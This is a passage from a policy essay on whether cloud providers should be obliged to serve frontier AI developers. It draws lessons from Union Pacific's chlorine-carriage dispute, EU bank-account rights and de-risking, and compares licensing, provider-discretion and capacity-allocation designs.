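The decision took about seven weeks. According to BHRRC's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which quotes the Guardian, the unit seems to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use AWS instead. Amazon did not comment. One company's refusal therefore protects the public only if the other sellers also refuse. On the earlier assumptions, a developer that lost its cluster halfway through a dangerous run could copy the partly trained model to another cloud for about $1,600 and continue there if that cloud had the chips.

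### The railway that had to carry chlorine

American railways have had both duties for decades. As common carriers, they must quote a price and terms to any customer who makes a reasonable request. Some customers ship chlorine, which is poisonous to inhale. In early 2009 Union Pacific declined to quote rates for carrying chlorine from Utah to four destinations in Texas and Louisiana. The trips would have averaged 1,900 miles and passed through two urban areas that the government considered likely targets for attack. The railway argued that the risk was unnecessary because each destination had plenty of chlorine within 300 miles, according to the Federal Register (2009).

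The railway asked its regulator, the Surface Transportation Board (STB), to settle the matter, and in June 2009 the STB ruled that it had to quote rates and provide the service. Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Decision on UP Petition* (2009) sets out the reasoning:

- A railway must carry hazardous goods if the safety agencies have issued comprehensive rules for them.
- It may ask for stricter precautions, but it has to prove that the existing rules are inadequate in its circumstances.
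- Union Pacific had not shown that the trips were unsafe, and it had carried chlorine for the same customer to two of the four destinations within the past two years.
- The Transportation Security Administration had told the STB that existing measures appropriately reduced the risks, and the STB would not substitute its own judgement.

The ruling avoids a conflict between the two duties by giving them to different bodies. Safety agencies decide whether and how chlorine may travel, and if they allow it, the railway must carry it. The railway cannot refuse a customer's cargo because it considers the cargo too dangerous or thinks the customer could do without it. A cloud company under the same kind of duty could not refuse a developer because it thought another AI model was unnecessary.

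Union Pacific could still make service unattractive. The same customer, US Magnesium, had complained in May 2009 about the railway's rates for shipping chlorine to two places in Arizona. In January 2010 the STB found the rates unreasonably high and capped them at about three and a half times the railway's variable costs. A federal appeals court upheld the decision that December, according to FindLaw's *Union Pac. R.R. Co. v. Surface Transp. Bd., No. 10-1019* (2010). Railways have also tried surcharges on toxic cargo, limits on where they would accept it and burdensome handling rules, and the STB stopped or severely limited most of these. A regulator that gave developers a right to compute could expect similar tactics from cloud providers, such as a "safety surcharge" that only outside developers pay.

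The dispute over liability went less clearly against the railway. Union Pacific could buy only $1.2 billion of insurance in 2012, but it estimated that a large chlorine leak in a major city could cost tens or hundreds of billions. It therefore wrote terms requiring shippers of toxic chemicals to cover every liability not caused by the railway's own negligence or fault. The STB declined to approve the terms in 2013, finding them too broad and poorly supported, according to its *Surface Transportation Board Denies Union Pacific Request*. They would have covered accidents unrelated to the chemicals, and smaller losses that the railway could insure against. But the STB did not object to such terms in general, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *STB Order on TIH Liability Indemnification* (2013), so a narrower version might have been approved.

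The railways still consider the arrangement unfair. *Why Do Freight Railroads Transport Hazmat?*, from their trade association, the AAR, argues that the rates the STB considers reasonable leave out part of the cost of carrying dangerous goods, and that shippers would make better decisions about producing and using chemicals if they paid the full cost. The association has an obvious interest in higher rates, but its economic point is sound and would also apply to a developer that rented chips at the market price and left others to bear the cost of an accident.

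The comparison with chlorine fails on safety rules. Chemists know what chlorine does when it leaks, so an agency can write rules for the tank, the route and the crew. In 2026, no American agency could have told a regulator that existing rules adequately reduced the risks of the independent developer's run. The STB's reasoning depended on comprehensive safety rules, and without them a duty to serve would leave nobody responsible for stopping a dangerous run.

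### Banks that must both check and serve

Banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions, or risk very large penalties. In the EU they must also serve some customers they might prefer to avoid. A 2014 directive gives anyone legally resident in the EU the right to a basic payment account, even without a fixed address. The bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application. It must refuse if opening the account would break the rules on money laundering, and it may refuse for a few other reasons, such as the customer already having an account in the country. If it refuses, it normally has to give its reasons in writing and tell the customer how to complain.

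This directive explicitly puts screening before the duty to serve, but a bank needs a legal ground to refuse a customer, not just a general feeling that the customer is risky. The right covers consumers but not companies. France goes further and lets a company that a bank has turned away ask the central bank to name a bank that must accept it. With a similar procedure for compute, a developer would not have to prove that a particular hyperscaler was essential to it.

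Business customers without such a right have fared worse, because a bank can lose far more from one bad customer than it earns from many good ones. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle US money-laundering charges. The following year Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer companies. One of them, Dahabshiil, which Somalis abroad used to send money home, sued Barclays in England. The court ordered Barclays to keep the account open temporarily, because Dahabshiil had an arguable case that the bank was abusing a dominant position. The two later settled. The European Banking Authority reported in 2022 that banks were still dropping whole categories of customers, including charities, asylum seekers and small payment companies.

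Bankers call this de-risking. It harms legitimate customers and can defeat the purpose of screening, since people who lose their accounts may turn to cash or less careful institutions.

The US export rule of November 2026 may tempt cloud companies to refuse legitimate customers. Under the rule, a supplier counts as knowing that its chips will serve restricted Chinese customers if it is aware that this is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Instead of investigating one doubtful customer, a data centre could stop serving every startup with a complicated ownership structure, which would cost it almost nothing if compute is scarce.

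### Honest caution and self-interest

A cloud company can treat an outsider more harshly than its own division without being dishonest. Suppose courts could make it pay a hypothetical $20 billion if a model trained on its chips caused a disaster, and that it decides only by comparing average gains and losses. In the earlier foreclosure example, it earned a margin of $278 million from renting to the independent developer, while a finished model was worth $2 billion to its owner. The table shows the highest chance of disaster the company would accept in each case.

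| Cloud company's liability | Renting to the developer | Training the same model itself |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 1.4% | 10% |
| Capped at $1.2 billion | 23% | No limit |

With full liability, the company would accept about seven times as much risk from its own model as from a customer's, because its own model earns it about seven times as much. A court looking for a lie behind this difference would not find one. A cap on liability makes the company far more willing to serve outsiders, but it also removes the financial restraint on the company's own training. Any cap should therefore apply only when the company rents out chips and has done the required checks. Whoever trains the model should bear the full liability.

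Intent is hard to prove, so a test for pretext would work better if it compared how a cloud company treats outside developers with how it treats its own AI division. A regulator could require the company to state in writing which safety condition a developer failed, and to show that its own division had met that condition. If the division had not, refusing the developer would be unlawful whatever the company believed.

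European competition law provides only part of a test for when a cloud company may refuse a customer. Under the 2025 Android Auto judgment, a dominant company may refuse access that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform. This exception would plausibly cover a customer that tried to break into the cluster. A developer whose model might later help criminals attack hospitals does not threaten the platform, so the cloud company would probably need another objective justification for refusing it.

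### Ramzanali's package and a reply

Few proposals for cloud regulation contain both duties. Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology combines neutrality rules, including an obligation to serve all customers on reasonable terms, with a duty on cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. It also proposes separating clouds from AI businesses, making switching easier, and limiting foreign ownership, such as by banning foreign companies from holding 25% of a provider. Ramzanali thinks each measure would be useful alone but that they work best together, and that identity checks would protect the system without impeding legitimate use.

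The essay does not explain what a provider should do once it knows who the customer is. An American company with well-known owners and no safety precautions would pass an identity check. Ramzanali's draft bill limits equal access to lawful and reasonable uses, but if the provider decides what is reasonable, it regains much of its old discretion. The package relies mainly on separation to prevent providers from refusing customers on a pretext, but a provider could still refuse them out of honest concern about liability.

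CNAS replied in the journal's forum in support of identity checks, but did not discuss neutrality or separation. It is concerned about Chinese access to American chips, and cites Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used Nvidia chips through AWS. This became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. CNAS argues that identity checks are no more a form of surveillance than the checks banks carry out, but does not mention that banks have also responded to their duties by dropping customers. Egan and Heim's proposal comes closer to preventing that, because the government would set the criteria for high-risk customers and tell providers which ones to refuse.

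### Four designs and three applicants

Four designs can be compared by how they would treat three applicants that each want 100,000 chips for 145 days. The designs are an unconditional duty to serve, the provider's discretion, a public licence followed by a duty to serve, and allocation by a regulator, which is assumed here to cover only licensed applicants. The first applicant is the independent developer, whose safety plan has been checked by an outside auditor. The second is a shell company that offers to pay in advance but won't say who owns it. The third is the cloud company's own model division, which has no safety plan.

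| Design | Independent developer | Shell company | Cloud company's own division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty to serve | Gets chips if any are free | Gets chips if any are free | Gets chips in its turn |
| Provider's discretion | Depends on the provider | Probably fails, but can try elsewhere | Gets chips, probably first |
| Public licence, then duty to serve | Gets chips if any are free | Gets none | Gets none until it has a licence |
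| Regulator allocates capacity | Competes for a place | Gets none | Gets none until it has a licence, then competes |

The procedures differ as much as the results. One plausible version of each would work like this:

| Design | Who decides on safety, and on what evidence | Time | Appeal | Who pays if the model causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty to serve | Nobody | Days | To the access regulator | Developer |
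| Provider's discretion | Cloud company, on whatever it can see or demand | Days | To a court, with little chance | Developer, and perhaps the cloud company |
| Public licence, then duty to serve | Safety regulator, on identity, plan and audit | About 60 days | To a specialist tribunal | Developer, and the cloud company if it skipped its checks |
| Regulator allocates capacity | Same as for a licence | Months, in rounds | To a tribunal, while the winner trains | Same as for a licence |

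An unconditional duty to serve would fully solve the pretext problem but do nothing about the safety problem. It would also clash with existing law. Under the November rule, the shell company's refusal to name its owners is a warning sign that a chip supplier has to resolve, and a data centre that had to serve the company anyway could not resolve it. An identity requirement would fix this but make the duty conditional. Even the railways' duty is conditional, because it covers only reasonable requests.

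Letting cloud providers decide whom to serve is quick and requires no new agency. It also lets them act on dangers the law didn't anticipate, which matters a lot while the technology changes faster than the law. But a shell company can keep applying to different providers until a less careful one accepts it, and an independent developer has no good way to challenge a refusal. If a provider has its own AI division, only the parent company can restrain that division.

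### A licence followed by a duty to serve

A public licence follows the example of railways and EU bank accounts. The safety regulator decides whether a training run may go ahead. If it approves the run, a cloud company with free capacity must accept the licence-holder on the company's published terms. The company cannot refuse on the grounds that the model is dangerous, because the regulator has already considered that.

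The regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. Before training, the regulator could examine who the developer is, how much compute it wants, how it will protect the model from theft, which abilities it will test for and which results would make it stop. The regulator could then make the licence depend on tests during the run. The independent developer would reach 10^26 FLOP after 29 days, and a five-day pause for testing at that point would cost about $30 million in rent, or 3% of its bill. That seems acceptable if the tests can detect dangerous abilities, but a pass would not prove the model safe.

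Delay would cost more if the developer had to reserve its cluster before the review. One hundred thousand chips cost $6 million a day, so a 60-day review would waste $360 million. A review as long as the STB's of Union Pacific's petition, about 16 weeks, would waste roughly $680 million. The developer should therefore be able to apply for a licence before it signs a contract, and to use the licence at any cloud that meets the security conditions.

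The rules also need to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous runs through, and if it counts as refusal, the agency can block a developer by doing nothing. It might be better to send overdue applications to the tribunal, which would have to rule within two weeks.

The cloud company would see the licence, the size of the run and its dates, but not the safety plan, because a plan that describes the model and its expected abilities would be very useful to a competitor. The shell company could likewise identify itself to the regulator in confidence if it had a commercial reason for secrecy. If its owners turned out to be respectable, it could apply for a licence like anyone else.

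Cloud companies would still need the power to act in an emergency. The rules could let them suspend a licensed run for 72 hours if they saw signs of theft or of a model attacking other systems, provided they told the regulator immediately. The regulator would then confirm the suspension or lift it, whereas AWS could cut Parler off indefinitely without anyone else's approval. A mistaken suspension would cost the developer $18 million in rent, so the cloud company should refund that amount and pay more if it had acted in bad faith.

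There are serious objections to this design. The United States has no agency with the staff to do the work, and the public might mistake a hurried licence for proof of safety. Established developers would also have more influence than newcomers over the licence conditions. If the regulator copied their internal procedures, a newcomer might need hundreds of employees to comply, and the licence would then shut out developers that cloud companies can no longer turn away. The regulator could limit this by specifying what developers must demonstrate and letting them choose how.

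### When every cluster is full

Even with licences, somebody has to choose which customers to serve in a shortage. American railway regulators have occasionally made similar choices. The Surface Transportation Board found that BNSF had cut its service to a coal shipper too far and ordered it to move millions of tons that it had not planned to carry, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank. But a railway can often run extra trains, though service gets somewhat worse for its other customers, whereas a full cluster cannot take a second frontier run.

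A regulator that allocated all large clusters would control who could develop frontier AI. It would face intense lobbying and would have to guess which licensed developer's model would be most useful. Singapore's competitions for data centre power were much simpler, because officials awarded electricity for buildings that would last for decades, and the winners could use them for whatever computing they liked.

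A narrower power might be enough. In a declared shortage, the regulator could take over part of the unreserved capacity at new sites and sell it to licence-holders at the market price. If several applied for the same cluster, the regulator could draw lots. A lottery wouldn't select for the best use of the chips, but it would be quick, hard to influence by lobbying and easy to check. One cluster of 100,000 chips could host only about two and a half runs of this size a year, so some developers would wait a long time. An appeal should lead to a place in a later round and not stop the winner's run, because stopping it would leave the cluster idle during the dispute.

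### Applying the licence to in-house training

A rule that applied only when someone sold compute would miss the cloud company's own division, which doesn't buy its compute. The licence therefore has to apply to the training run, on any cluster above the threshold, whoever owns the chips. That would also cover companies such as SpaceX that train in their own data centres.

Such a company's records of its own training runs are a weak safeguard, because it could record one large run as several smaller ones. Outside inspectors could compare the records with the number of chips installed and the electricity the site uses. A cluster of 100,000 recent chips draws about 200 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from a power company. Electricity use would not reveal what the chips were computing, so the inspectors would also need access to the software that schedules the work.

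The hardest case is a cloud company's own division that has failed to get a licence but already holds the chips. If the division can keep 100,000 chips idle while it writes a safety plan, an independent developer that has met every legal requirement has to wait. The cloud company should have to offer those chips to licence-holders until its division qualifies. Since a frontier run needs the whole cluster for months, the division might then have to wait for the developer's run to finish, so it has a good reason to write the plan early.
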